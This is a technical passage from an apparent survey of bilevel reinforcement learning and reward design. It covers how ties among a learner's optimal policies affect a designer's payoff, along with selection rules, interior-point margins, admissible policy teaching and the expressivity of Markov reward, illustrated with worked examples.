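Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, state that *PARL* assumes a unique optimum for the learner. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, attribute to it the stronger assumption that the return curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Ordinary returns do not satisfy this. In the two-route example, the return is $3+q(x-1)$, where $q$ is the probability of the target route, and this is a straight line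 in $q$ whatever the bonus $x$. Uniqueness is a milder assumption, and in this example it fails only at $x=1$, which is the bonus an optimistic designer picks.

### Regularising the learner

Adding entropy with weight $\tau$, which is also called the temperature, gives the learner the objective $3+q(x-1)+\tau H(q)$, where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the choice between the routes. The best probability for the learner, $q_\tau(x)$, follows the quantal response formula from the previous section, so it has a slope at every bonus:

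$$\frac{dq_\tau}{dx}=\frac{q_\tau(1-q_\tau)}{\tau}.$$

At $\tau=0.1$ and a bonus of 1.2, the learner takes the target route with probability 0.88. At a bonus of 1, the probability is one half for every $\tau$. At $\tau=0.1$, its slope with respect to the bonus there is 2.5, so gradient ascent can now improve the bonus.

Shen and colleagues use regularisation inside a penalty method, which avoids second derivatives. The method optimises the reward and a policy together, and subtracts $\lambda$ times the policy's shortfall from the designer's payoff, where the shortfall is the maximum return minus the policy's return. If the payoff before the penalty always lies between $-C/2$ and $C/2$, and $\lambda$ is at least $C/\delta$, then for any reward and policy whose penalised payoff is within $\epsilon$ of the best, the shortfall is at most $\delta+\epsilon/\lambda$.

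This bound also holds without regularisation, but optimising the reward and policy together then assumes that the learner breaks ties in the designer's favour. Suppose the budget is 1 and the designer gets 1 for the target route. The penalised payoff $q-\lambda q(1-x)$ is highest at $x=1$ and $q=1$ for any positive $\lambda$, so the method would report a payoff of 1 for a bonus whose pessimistic value is 0. Shen and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their extension to two competing learners, where they choose both the reward and the equilibrium that is best for the designer.

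Differentiating the penalty requires all maximisers of a given reward to have the same derivative of return with respect to the reward parameters. This condition fails in the two-route example at $x=1$, where the derivative is 1 for the target route and 0 for the other. It holds in the grid with twenty best routes, where each route returns $\gamma^5R$ and so has the derivative $\gamma^5$, but only nine of those routes are worth anything to the designer. The condition therefore ensures that the gradient exists, but not that tied routes are equally good for the designer.

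Their convergence theorem assumes $\tau>0$, which makes the learner's optimal policy unique. They allow any strongly convex regulariser, and which one is used determines what the learner does at a tie. At $x=1$, entropy gives the target route a probability of 50%, while a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy that takes that route 1% of the time gives it 1%. Neither probability depends on the temperature $\tau$, so a designer who sees the same answer at several temperatures may only be seeing the effect of the regulariser.

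### What a wrong assumption costs

Suppose again that the designer values the target route at 2 and pays the bonus personally, so the expected payoff is $(2-x)q$. In each row below, the designer picks the best bonus for an assumed learner. The last column gives the payoff if the deployed learner maximises the reward exactly, with no regularisation.

| Assumed learner | Bonus chosen | Payoff expected | Payoff from an exact maximiser |
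|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, ties broken in the designer's favour | 1 | 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| $\tau=0.01$ | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| $\tau=0.1$ | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| $\tau=0.5$ | 1 | 0.50 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| $\tau=1$ | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 |

Mild regularisation happens to help here, because the chosen bonus is well above the amount that creates a tie, so an exact maximiser has to take the target route. Under strong regularisation, at $\tau=1$, the assumed learner takes the target route 36% of the time even though it gives less reward, so the designer saves money by offering a small bonus, but an exact maximiser never takes the target route for that bonus.

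Assuming too little randomness is also costly, as in the quantal response example in the previous section.

### Naming the selection rule and optimising for it

Zeng and colleagues object to fixed regularisation for this kind of reason: a reward that is optimal for a regularised learner may do badly with an unregularised one. They treat regularisation as a temporary aid and reduce it towards zero during the search. Their target is the original problem with an explicit selection rule. For a designer who maximises a payoff, it is

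$$\max_x f\big(x,\pi^*(x)\big),\qquad \pi^*(x)=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi^*(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[H(\pi(\cdot|s))\big].$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state. Among all policies that maximise the designed reward, the rule selects the one whose action choices are most random on average, weighting each state by this share.

Their central lemma states that this policy is unique, and that the optimum of the entropy-regularised problem tends to it as $\tau$ goes to zero. To prove uniqueness, they suppose that two different maximisers both have the largest weighted entropy. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a third policy, which is also a maximiser because return is linear in occupancy. But entropy is strictly concave, so a mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the average of their entropies. The third policy therefore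 has a larger weighted entropy than either, which is a contradiction.

The limit follows from comparing $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\tau$, the optimum at temperature $\tau$. $\pi_\tau$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ on return plus $\tau$ times entropy, and its return cannot be higher, so it must have at least as much entropy. As $\tau$ shrinks, the entropy term matters less, so the return of $\pi_\tau$ approaches the maximum. Any limit is therefore a maximiser with at least as much entropy as $\pi^*$, and $\pi^*$ is the only such policy.

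The lemma's exploration assumption has two parts. The starting distribution must give every state probability at least some $\rho_{\min}>0$, and every policy must produce an ergodic chain of states, which roughly means that the chain keeps returning to every state and settles into one long-run pattern. The proof depends only on the first part, which removes the ties that come from unvisited states. If the learner trains from a narrow set of starting points, those ties remain, and weighted entropy does not select among them.

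The selected policy may not suit the designer. In the grid with twenty best routes, the selected policy's route passes through the marked cell about 44% of the time at $\gamma=0.9$ and 41% at $\gamma=0.5$. The discount factor affects this percentage because it weights randomness in early moves more heavily than in later ones.

No selection rule is needed if the optimistic and pessimistic values are equal, which means that either the maximiser is unique or all maximisers are worth the same to the designer. Zeng and colleagues make this point for reward shaping.

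### Cost, conditions and experiments

The algorithm keeps two policies. One, $\pi$, maximises the designed reward plus entropy. The other, $\pi^L$, also takes the designer's payoff into account, with a small weight $w$. The reward then moves in the direction

$$\nabla_x f(x,\pi^L)+\frac{1}{w}\Big(\nabla_x J(x,\pi^L)-\nabla_x J(x,\pi)\Big),$$

which raises rewards along the path that is better for the designer and lowers them along the path that the learner would otherwise take. In the two-route example with a paying designer, at $x=1$, $\tau=0.1$ and $w=0.01$, $\pi$ takes the target route with probability 0.500 and $\pi^L$ with probability 0.525. The formula gives a slope of about 1.97, close to the true slope of 2, without any second derivatives.

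Zeng and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-10}$ samples to bring the expected squared gradient down to $\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a fixed $\tau$, it needs $\epsilon^{-3}$. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes about 1,000 times as many samples in the first case and 8 times as many in the second. Both results concern stationary points, where the gradient is zero, and such a point may not be the best reward. The theorem's schedule reduces $\tau$ in proportion to $k^{-1/20}$ after $k$ steps, so a million steps only halve it.

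A more serious limitation is that the theorems assume an invertible Hessian at every temperature, including zero, with a fixed bound on how close to singular it can get. At a bonus of 1 the return is 3 whatever the learner does, so its Hessian is zero and the assumption fails. The same assumption supports a claim that the regularised policy lies within a constant times $\tau$ of the limiting one, with the same constant for all rewards. This claim is false near a tie. At a bonus of $1+\tau$, the regularised learner takes the target route with probability 0.73 however small $\tau$ is, while an exact maximiser always takes it. The convergence guarantee therefore excludes ties, although the lemma covers them.

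In the first experiment, the designer places a goal in a 10 by 10 grid, and the learner loses reward in proportion to its squared distance from the goal. The designer wants the goal near the centre but also wants the learner to move down and right. The second aim matters enough that the best goal is the bottom-right corner, which the algorithm finds. Versions with a large or a small fixed $\tau$ end up with worse payoffs, as does a simpler method that ignores how the learner responds to the reward.

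This supports reducing $\tau$, but it is a weak test of the selection rule. With the goal in the bottom-right corner, every optimal move is down or right, so all maximisers are worth the same to the designer. Ties affect the scores of other placements. At a goal in the interior, for example, the learner cannot stand still and all four moves are equally good, but the designer wants only two of them.

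The second experiment trains a small language model to write cheerful tweets, with a rule-based sentiment scorer in place of human judges. The algorithm again beats the simpler method and also the standard procedure of fitting a reward model once and then training the language model on it. Zeng and colleagues set the regularisation weight to zero throughout this experiment, so the lemma does not determine which maximiser the model reaches.

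### What "removing uniqueness" means

Saxena and colleagues (July 2026) list removing the unique-optimum assumption among their contributions. They also reduce the sample complexity to about $\epsilon^{-2}$, apart from errors caused by the limits of the policy class and of the value estimates. They remove only the assumption of *global* uniqueness. The learner may have several optimal parameter settings, but at every reward the algorithm visits, one of them must have an invertible Hessian. That optimum is then isolated from the others and moves smoothly as the reward changes a little, and the algorithm follows it.

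The condition therefore allows several isolated maxima of equal value but not a continuum of them. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the maximising occupancy measures are either a single point or a continuum, so any tie violates the condition. Saxena and colleagues avoid such ties by keeping entropy regularisation in the learner's objective. They also assume that the learner's return satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the slope can be small only near the maximum. In a finite process with an unrestricted policy class and full coverage of the states, entropy regularisation already makes the optimal policy unique. Allowing several maxima then only accommodates different parameter settings that produce the same policy, as when two units of a neural network swap roles. It helps more with restricted policy classes, where separate optima can behave differently. Saxena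 and colleagues explain that they require isolated maxima because the designer's payoff has no meaningful gradient if the learner's response can jump or split.

### The training procedure as the selection rule

Arbel and Mairal (2022) argue in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps* that when the inner problem has several solutions, a bilevel problem is ambiguous until someone specifies a selection map, a function that chooses one of them. The $g$ in Zeng and colleagues' objective is one such map. Arbel and Mairal also show that a common practical method, differentiating through a limited number of the follower's training steps, solves games defined this way up to an error caused by stopping early. They propose a correction that removes this error.

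Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, let the training algorithm itself settle ties. Their designer maximises the expected payoff of whatever policy a fixed, randomised algorithm returns, so ties cause no ambiguity. To get a gradient without differentiating through training, they replace each sampled reward $r$, known to lie between $-R$ and $R$, with either $2R$ or $-2R$, with probabilities that keep the mean at $r$. If $R=1$ and $r=0.5$, the learner receives $+2$ with probability 0.625 and $-2$ with probability 0.375. The reward parameters then affect training only through these known probabilities, so the designer can run training many times and adjust the probabilities to make the draws from runs that ended well more likely.

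When the designer and learner have the same accuracy, this takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-8}$ samples. The result also applies only to the algorithm the designer simulated. A deployed learner may break ties differently if it has a different starting point or step size, or if it trains on the original rewards instead of the noisy two-valued ones.

Even with the same algorithm, the result can depend on whether the learner is retrained from scratch each time the reward changes (a cold start) or continues from its previous policy (a warm start). Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, found that the two can lead to different solutions. They also found that with warm starts, the inner solution can encode a surprising amount of information about the outer objective, even if the outer problem has few parameters. According to the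 summary in *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023), their proofs concern quadratic problems, and their experiments cover dataset distillation and learned data augmentation. They did not study reward design, but the same effects can occur there.

An unregularised learner adjusts $q$ by following the slope of its return, $x-1$. At a bonus of exactly 1 the slope is zero, so the learner keeps whatever $q$ it had. If the paying designer lowers the bonus from 1.1 to 1 with warm starts, the learner arrives with $q$ near 1 and the payoff looks close to 1. Raising the bonus from 0.9 to 1 instead leaves both $q$ and the payoff near 0. A new learner that starts at even odds gives 0.5. The reward is the same in all three cases, and only the starting policy differs. A designer who plans to deploy the reward with new learners should therefore freeze it after tuning and train several of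 them from scratch, because the payoff recorded during tuning may come from a policy learned under an earlier bonus.

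## Changing the reward so that every maximiser is acceptable

In the two-route example, the payoff was hardest to predict at a bonus of 1, where the routes tie. At a bonus of 1.5, the target route earns 0.5 more than the other, so every learner that maximises the reward takes it, whatever its starting policy or regulariser. A designer who can change the reward to avoid a harmful tie therefore doesn't need to know how the learner breaks ties.

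This is the same idea as the extra cent in contract theory, but a reward can have many entries to adjust, and a change in the wrong direction makes the bad response the only optimal one. Wu and colleagues published a systematic way to find a safe change in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025, after a 2024 preprint.

### Regions of rewards and the margin

In their model, the designer may add a bonus $x_i\ge 0$ to each of several permitted states, and the bonuses may sum to at most a budget $C$. The designer's payoff is the expected discounted number of visits to those states. For each policy $\pi$, consider all the bonuses that make it a maximiser:

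$$\mathcal{P}_\pi=\{x : R_x(\pi)\ge R_x(\pi')\ \text{for every policy }\pi'\}.$$

Return is linear in the bonuses, so each of these inequalities has a flat boundary, and the region $\mathcal{P}_\pi$ is convex. Regions of different policies can overlap, and the policies tie wherever they do. A reward is an interior point of $\mathcal{P}_\pi$ if $\pi$ remains a maximiser after any small enough change to the bonuses. Its margin is the largest $c$ such that $\pi$ remains a maximiser whenever the absolute values of the changes sum to at most $c$.

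In the two-route example, the target route's region is $x\ge 1$ and the other route's is $x\le 1$. A policy that mixes the two routes is a maximiser only at $x=1$, so its region is a single point with no interior. Wu and colleagues prove that a search can ignore such mixtures. If a randomised policy is best for the designer under some reward, each deterministic policy it mixes is just as good for the designer and has a region that contains the mixture's region.

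Some deterministic policies also have regions without an interior. In one of their grids, two branches lead to two bonus states, and one action at the fork sends the learner down either branch with equal probability. That action is optimal only if the branches are worth exactly the same, which happens on the line $x_1=x_2+1$. A designer who solved for an optimal policy and happened to get this one would find that its region has no interior, even though the region for the policy that always takes the upper branch has a large one.

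### Why interior points remove harmful ties

At a reward in the interior of a good policy's region, the optimistic and pessimistic values are equal, because no policy that is worse for the designer can tie with the good one. Suppose one did, and lower every bonus by the same small amount $t$. Each policy's return falls by $t$ times its visits to the bonus states, and those visits are the designer's payoff. The good policy therefore loses more than the worse one and falls behind it, however small $t$ is, which contradicts the assumption that the reward was in the interior.

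This argument doesn't make the maximiser unique. Wu and colleagues remove an obstacle from the two-route grid so that two paths pass through the bonus cell and two others lead to the goal worth 3. The two paths in each pair earn the same reward whatever the bonus, so no bonus produces a unique maximiser. With a large enough bonus, however, both maximising paths visit the bonus cell, so either is acceptable to the designer.

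The margin also ensures that the designer still gets the full payoff if the learner misperceives the bonuses, as long as the total error is smaller than the margin. This helps even if the only errors are the designer's own rounding errors. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* notes that the set of follower equilibria can be very sensitive to the leader's decision, which can invalidate numerical methods because in practice the leader often computes only an approximate optimum. With a margin of zero, if a solver returns a bonus of 0.9999 instead of 1, the target route no longer maximises the reward.

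### When an interior point exists

The interior of the target route's region consists of the bonuses above 1, so the designer can reach it with any budget above 1 but not with a budget of exactly 1. Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, a reward in the interior of an optimal region exists exactly when the designer can reach the best optimistic payoff without spending the whole budget.

Spare budget is enough because the designer can take a reward that reaches that payoff and spread a little of the remaining budget equally over all the permitted states. Each policy's return then rises in proportion to the designer's payoff from it. Among the policies that previously tied for the highest return, those best for the designer now have the highest return, and if the increase is small, policies that previously had lower returns still fall below them. Any remaining ties are harmless, and if the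 reward still lacks room to vary in every direction, a further small adjustment to one bonus provides it. Conversely, if every optimal reward uses the whole budget, the permitted rewards in an optimal region all lie on the budget limit, so they form a set with no interior.

The condition is also necessary for any reward to guarantee that payoff when policies tie. Suppose some reward, interior or not, has a pessimistic value equal to the best optimistic payoff. Every deterministic policy that is worse for the designer must then fall short of the maximum by a positive amount. The designer can slightly reduce one of the bonuses without making any of those policies optimal, and this leaves some budget unspent, so an interior point exists. Therefore, if a designer's optimal rewards all exhaust the budget, no placement of the bonuses can guarantee the best payoff. The designer can only raise the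 budget or accept a lower target. The argument about lowering every bonus works for any policy's region, so the designer can look for an interior point that guarantees a slightly smaller payoff.

In practice, the size of the surplus also matters. With a budget of 1.5, the designer can set the bonus to 1.5, which gives a margin of 0.5. A learner that randomises and stops within 0.01 of the maximum return then takes the target route at least 98% of the time. With a budget of 1.01, the best margin is 0.01, and a learner with the same tolerance can avoid the target route completely, even though both designs have a pessimistic value of 1.

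### From a margin to a guarantee for imperfect learners

The gap $b$ matters for learners that don't quite reach the maximum. It is the difference in return between the maximisers and the best deterministic policy that isn't a maximiser. In the two-route example the gap equals the margin, but in general it can be much smaller, because the margin is measured in changes to the bonuses and the gap in discounted return. For example, if a policy reaches a bonus state only after twenty steps at $\gamma=0.9$, the visit has a discounted weight of 0.12, so a margin of 0.1 guarantees a lead of only about 0.012 over a policy that never goes there.

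Wu and colleagues prove two bounds that use the gap. If the learner may pick any policy within $\epsilon$ of the maximum, including randomised ones, an interior point guarantees the designer at least $1-\epsilon/b$ of the best payoff. For a learner with entropy regularisation at temperature $\tau$ and $|A|$ actions, the guaranteed fraction is

$$1-\frac{2\tau\log|A|}{b(1-\gamma)}.$$

Suppose the temperature is 0.001, the gap is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9 and there are four actions. The entropy of each choice of action is at most $\log 4\approx 1.386$, and the discounted number of steps is 10, so the total entropy is at most 13.86. The proof allows the learner's return to fall below the maximum by up to twice this total times the temperature, or 0.0277. Every deterministic policy that is not a maximiser has a return at least 0.5 below the maximum, so these policies make up at most 0.0277/0.5,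 or 5.5%, of the learner's behaviour. The designer keeps about 94% of the payoff.

The factor of 2 is unnecessary. Entropy is never negative, so the learner can gain at most 13.86 in entropy, and the same argument guarantees about 97%. The discount factor matters much more. At $\gamma=0.99$ with the same gap, the published bound guarantees only about 45%, and above a temperature of about 0.0018 it guarantees nothing.

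### Finding the reward, and how it did in experiments

A 6 by 6 grid with four actions has $4^{36}$ deterministic policies, about $5\times 10^{21}$, so a designer can't examine the regions one by one. Wu and colleagues instead use mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The first program finds the best optimistic payoff, and the second looks for the reward with the largest margin among those that achieve it. The margin condition covers infinitely many changes, but the region is convex, so it's enough to check that the policy stays optimal when each bonus alone goes up or down by $c$.

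They tested this in three environments where an attacker (the learner) faces a defender (the designer) who places decoys. The first is a 6 by 6 grid in which each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and sideways otherwise. Two real targets are worth 1 each to the attacker, and the defender can divide a budget of 4 between two decoys. The second is a 10 by 10 grid with three decoys. The third is an attack graph, in which the attacker moves between machines on a network towards one real target and two decoys, and moves can fail.

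The baseline was the standard method, which returns any reward that is optimal if ties are broken in the designer's favour. Both methods give the same optimistic payoff in each environment. The table gives the designer's payoff from the worst policy whose return is within a tiny tolerance of the maximum.

| Environment | Worst case, standard reward | Worst case, interior reward | Margin of interior reward | Total bonus, standard / interior |
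|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 grid | 0.398 | 0.433 | 0.087 | 3.72 / 3.99 |
| 10 by 10 grid | 0.494 | 0.495 | 0.061 | 2.90 / 4.00 |
| Attack graph | 0.248 | 0.655 | 1.333 | 1.22 / 4.00 |

In the attack graph, more than half the payoff under the standard reward depends on how the attacker breaks ties. In the 10 by 10 grid there is hardly any difference, and Wu and colleagues can't tell numerically whether the standard reward was already an interior point. The last column shows that the interior rewards get their protection by using all or nearly all of the budget, which is free in this model up to the limit. A designer who had to pay for the bonuses would need to weigh the margin against their cost.

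In the 6 by 6 grid, the results are worse at larger tolerances. At $\epsilon=0.001$, the worst case is 0.379 for the interior reward and 0.107 for the standard one. The interior reward's worst case is about 12.5% below the best payoff, which by the bound $1-\epsilon/b$ is possible only if the gap is at most about 0.008, less than a tenth of the margin. With a gap that small, the entropy bound at $\tau=0.001$ is vacuous for any discount factor above about 0.65. The measured payoff at that temperature was still the full 0.433. The interior reward can therefore work well even where the bound guarantees nothing, but a designer can't know in advance that it will.

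Entropy-regularised attackers also show the effect of a selection rule when policies tie. With the standard reward in the 6 by 6 grid, the defender gets 0.414 at $\tau=10^{-5}$, between the worst case of 0.398 and the best case of 0.433. The corresponding figure for the attack graph is 0.500.

When the learner is very erratic, the designer does better by modelling it than by relying on an interior reward. At $\tau=0.1$ in the 10 by 10 grid, an interior reward gives the defender 0.0012, while a reward designed for that temperature gives 0.194.

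The second program took 10 to 20 rounds of bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible margins. On a laptop, each round took 0.2 to 354 seconds in the 6 by 6 grid and 1.9 to 85 seconds in the larger one. Rounds were slowest when the program had to prove a proposed margin impossible. These times are practical for networks of a few dozen machines. However, the method needs a complete model of the process and a variable for every state and action, so it can't be used for anything like a language model.

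### What robustness costs the designer

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* bounds how much the leader in a finite game loses by protecting against small near-ties. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and an inducibility gap $\Delta$ larger than $\epsilon$, the leader loses at most $\epsilon/\Delta$ compared with the strong equilibrium, which is 0.02 when $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\Delta=0.5$.

The proof constructs the safe strategy by taking the optimistic optimum and mixing in, with weight $\epsilon/\Delta$, another strategy under which the desired response leads by $\Delta$. The mixture gives that response a lead of at least $\epsilon$. The same construction works for rewards because return is linear in them. In the two-route example with a budget of 1.5, the optimistic optimum is a bonus of 1, and a bonus of 1.5 gives the target route a lead of 0.5. For $\epsilon=0.01$, the designer mixes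 the two bonuses with weights 0.98 and 0.02 to get a bonus of 1.01.

The leader's guaranteed payoff changes continuously with the tolerance while the tolerance is below $\Delta$, but it can jump once the tolerance reaches $\Delta$. With a budget of 1.5 and a learner that picks a single route, the designer can guarantee a payoff of 1 for any tolerance up to 0.5, but nothing for a larger tolerance.

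*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* gives a game in which the robust strategy guarantees at least 0.25 more, on the same scale from 0 to 1, than either the optimistic strategy or one that ignores the follower's incentives and prepares for every possible response. But the exact algorithm for finding the robust strategy takes time exponential in the number of follower responses. With twenty responses, there are already about a million possible sets of near-optimal ones. In a Markov decision process, each response is a whole policy, so the designer needs methods that use the structure of the process.

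### Keeping every near-optimal policy away from forbidden actions

Wu and colleagues' designer adds bonuses to obtain visits. The designer in the model of Banihashem and colleagues instead changes an existing reward $\bar r$, in any of its entries, to keep the learner away from forbidden actions. Let $\Pi_\epsilon(r)$ be the deterministic policies whose score under $r$ falls short of the maximum by less than $\epsilon$, where the score $\rho$ is the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Let $\Pi_{\text{adm}}$ be the deterministic policies that take no forbidden action in any state they visit. The problem is then

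$$\min_{r}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi_\epsilon(r)}\ \|\bar r-r\|_2-\lambda\,\rho(\pi,\bar r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \Pi_\epsilon(r)\subseteq\Pi_{\text{adm}}.$$

The first term is the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the entries. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, credits the designer for how well the learner does on the original task. The inner maximum takes the worst case over how the learner breaks ties, as Banihashem and colleagues note. Admissibility is stricter than these two terms because it is a constraint, so a single near-optimal policy that takes a forbidden action disqualifies the reward.

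In related work on reward poisoning, an attacker changes a reward to make the learner adopt one specific policy, and algorithms can solve the resulting problems efficiently. Allowing any admissible policy makes the problem much harder, even though it gives the designer more ways to succeed. There can be exponentially many admissible policies, each requiring a different minimum change to the reward, and no simple rule identifies which policy requires the smallest change.

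The NP-hardness theorem mentioned earlier already holds for $\lambda=0$, where only the cost of the change matters. For any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, it's NP-hard to distinguish problems with a cost of at most $\xi$ from problems with a cost above

$$\xi\cdot\sqrt{(|S|\,|A|)^{1-p}}.$$

With 100 states, four actions and $p=0.1$, the factor is about 15. The theorem is about how the difficulty grows in the worst case, so it doesn't show that a particular problem of this size is hard. Fixing the tolerance or the discount factor doesn't help.

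### A surrogate that pays for harmless ties

Banihashem and colleagues replace this problem with a more manageable one. The designer picks one admissible policy and requires every near-optimal policy to agree with it in all the states it visits. Any reward that satisfies this is also valid for the original problem, so the surrogate sacrifices no safety. It may cost more than necessary, but its worst-case objective exceeds the optimum by at most

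$$\frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\,|A|},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest positive share of discounted time that any deterministic policy spends in a state.

If the learner's actions don't affect where it goes next, the surrogate has an exact solution. Suppose the learner spends a fifth of its time in a certain state, and $\epsilon=0.1$. The chosen action then needs a lead of $0.1/0.2=0.5$ there. If a forbidden action earns 3 and the only admissible one earns 2, the smallest sufficient change lowers the first to 2.25 and raises the second to 2.75, and its size is about 1.06. Changing only one action's reward would take a larger change, because size depends on the squares of the individual changes.

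Suppose instead that two admissible actions earn 2 each and the forbidden one earns 0. The original problem requires no change to the reward in this state. The surrogate still has to separate the two admissible actions by 0.5, which requires a reward change of about 0.35 with no gain in safety.

The general error bound is loose. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and a process that has 24 states and four actions and spends 3% of its time in its least-visited state, the bound allows an error of about 33, while all the objective values in the experiments lie between −10 and 18.

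For general processes the surrogate is still NP-hard, so Banihashem and colleagues use a local search. It starts with the admissible policy that does best on the original task. For each state this policy visits, the search temporarily forbids the policy's action there, finds the best remaining policy, and estimates how much the reward must change to induce it. If the total objective improves, the search continues from the new policy; otherwise it tries the next state, so the result is never worse than the starting point.

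They tested the search in three small navigation problems with $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. In the first, the learner must keep away from the edge of a cliff. In the second, the designer forbids the action that leads to the most valuable of three goals, because someone might hack that action. In the third, the learner earns 10 for stepping on grass that the designer wants to protect. Lower values in the table are better. The greedy baseline picks the policy that minimises the largest sacrifice in any one state.

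| Environment | Best admissible policy | Greedy baseline | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Hacked action | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

Near the cliff, the greedy policy moves back and forth between the starting cell and the one below it, which is admissible but never reaches the goal. With the hacked action, the local search leads the learner to a goal worth 5 instead of the second-best goal, worth 10, because inducing that behaviour requires a much smaller change to the reward. The search matches or beats both baselines in every case, but without the true optimum for comparison, we can't tell how far its results are from the best possible.

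The guarantee covers only deterministic policies, so the designer needs a larger tolerance for a learner that randomises. If every inadmissible policy falls short of the maximum by at least $100\epsilon$, then a learner within $\epsilon$ of the maximum can give such policies at most 1% of the weight in its mixture.

### Differences that the permitted bonuses cannot reach

Wu and colleagues' equivalence between interior points and safety depends on the designer caring about visits to the same states that can carry bonuses. In the grid with twenty best routes, every positive bonus on the final cell is an interior point, but the pessimistic value is 0 because the designer cares about a different cell. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* doesn't help there, because no reward gives any route a higher return than the others, so the inducibility gap is zero.

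For a general objective, Wu and colleagues therefore consider the space of all rewards $r(s,a)$, which has one dimension for each state-action pair. An interior point in this larger space makes the maximising occupancy measure unique, and so removes every tie that could affect the payoff. But the permitted rewards may not include such a point, and Wu and colleagues do not establish exactly when they do. Uniqueness is also a stronger condition than the designer needs.

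If the designer can set the reward for every state and action, there is always a reward whose maximisers are all acceptable. The designer can choose an acceptable deterministic policy and give a reward of 1 whenever the learner takes the same action as this policy and 0 otherwise. The learner then gets the maximum only if it agrees with the policy in every state it visits. Harmful ties therefore result from limited access to the reward or limited knowledge of which actions are acceptable. Limited knowledge is the more serious problem in most applications, since a designer who knew an acceptable action for every state would have little need for a learner.

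### Sets of policies that no reward singles out

Beyond safety, a designer sometimes wants all the acceptable policies, and no others, to be optimal, so that the learner can choose freely among them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that this is sometimes impossible, even for a designer who can set every entry of the reward. A Markov reward, in their sense, depends on the current state and action (and possibly the next state) but not on the earlier history.

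In their main example, the learner moves between two states and has two actions in each. The acceptable policies are the two that use different actions in the two states. One takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and the other does the reverse. If both policies are optimal, the two actions must be equally good in each state, so the two policies that use the same action everywhere are also optimal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) calls this the entailment case. In a grid version, the task is to pick any direction and always move that way, and no Markov reward expresses it.

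Unvisited states cause a second kind of failure, because two policies that differ only in a state neither reaches will tie under every reward.

Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible sets are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small processes, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets were inexpressible, and their proportion rose as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

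These results are less discouraging if the designer only cares about safety. Safety requires every maximiser to be acceptable, but some acceptable policies can fall short of the maximum reward. In the two-state example, the designer can pick one of the two acceptable policies and reward the learner for agreeing with it. The drawback is that the learner never uses the other policy.

Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement that suits near-ties, in which acceptable policies may differ in return as long as each of them beats every unacceptable one. Suppose only the policy that takes action 2 in both states is unacceptable. No reward makes exactly the other three optimal. But if the states alternate and $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 meets the weaker requirement. The policy that always takes action 1 returns 10, the two mixed ones return about 5.3 and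 4.7, and the unacceptable one returns 0. Any deterministic policy that falls short of the maximum by less than 10 is therefore acceptable.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives an efficient algorithm for checking whether a given set of policies is expressible. It compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state, using a linear program that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The hardness theorem for admissible policy teaching concerns a different problem. Abel and colleagues start from an explicit list of policies that must all be optimal, whereas Banihashem and colleagues' designer must search the exponentially many policies that avoid the forbidden actions for the one that can be induced with the smallest change to the reward.

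The same reward may have to work in several environments. Abel and colleagues prove that even when a set of policies can be expressed by some reward in each environment, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. The weaker goal of making every maximiser acceptable can again be met, provided some policy is acceptable in every environment. A reward that rewards agreement with that policy works in any environment with the same states and actions, because the argument doesn't depend on the transitions.

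A designer can express more with several rewards, each with its own threshold, than with a single reward that the learner maximises. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a single reward with a threshold can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones exactly when no mixture of acceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of unacceptable ones. With several rewards and thresholds, it's enough that no unacceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of acceptable ones. Deterministic policies always meet this second condition, unless an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one have the same occupancy measure.

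In the two-state example, Miura needs two rewards. At $\gamma=0.9$ the discounted number of steps is 10, and the two thresholds together require the discounted number of times the learner takes action 2 to be between 2 and 8. Both acceptable policies meet this requirement. The other two fail because one always takes action 2, for a count of 10, and the other never does. However, a learner that tosses a coin at the start to choose which of the two failing policies to follow has an average count of 5, so it passes even though every run is unacceptable.

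## Predicting which maximiser a learner reaches in exactly solvable cases

A designer who cannot remove a harmful tie by changing the reward can try to predict which maximiser the learner will return. In small problems with a known algorithm, the designer can work this out.

A learner chooses among three answers, A, B and C. The designed reward is 1 for A or B and 0 for C, and the designer wants B. Every policy that never chooses C is a maximiser, so the optimistic value is 1 and the pessimistic value is 0. Standard algorithms reach very different maximisers here, even from the same starting policy.

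### Explicit tie-breaking rules
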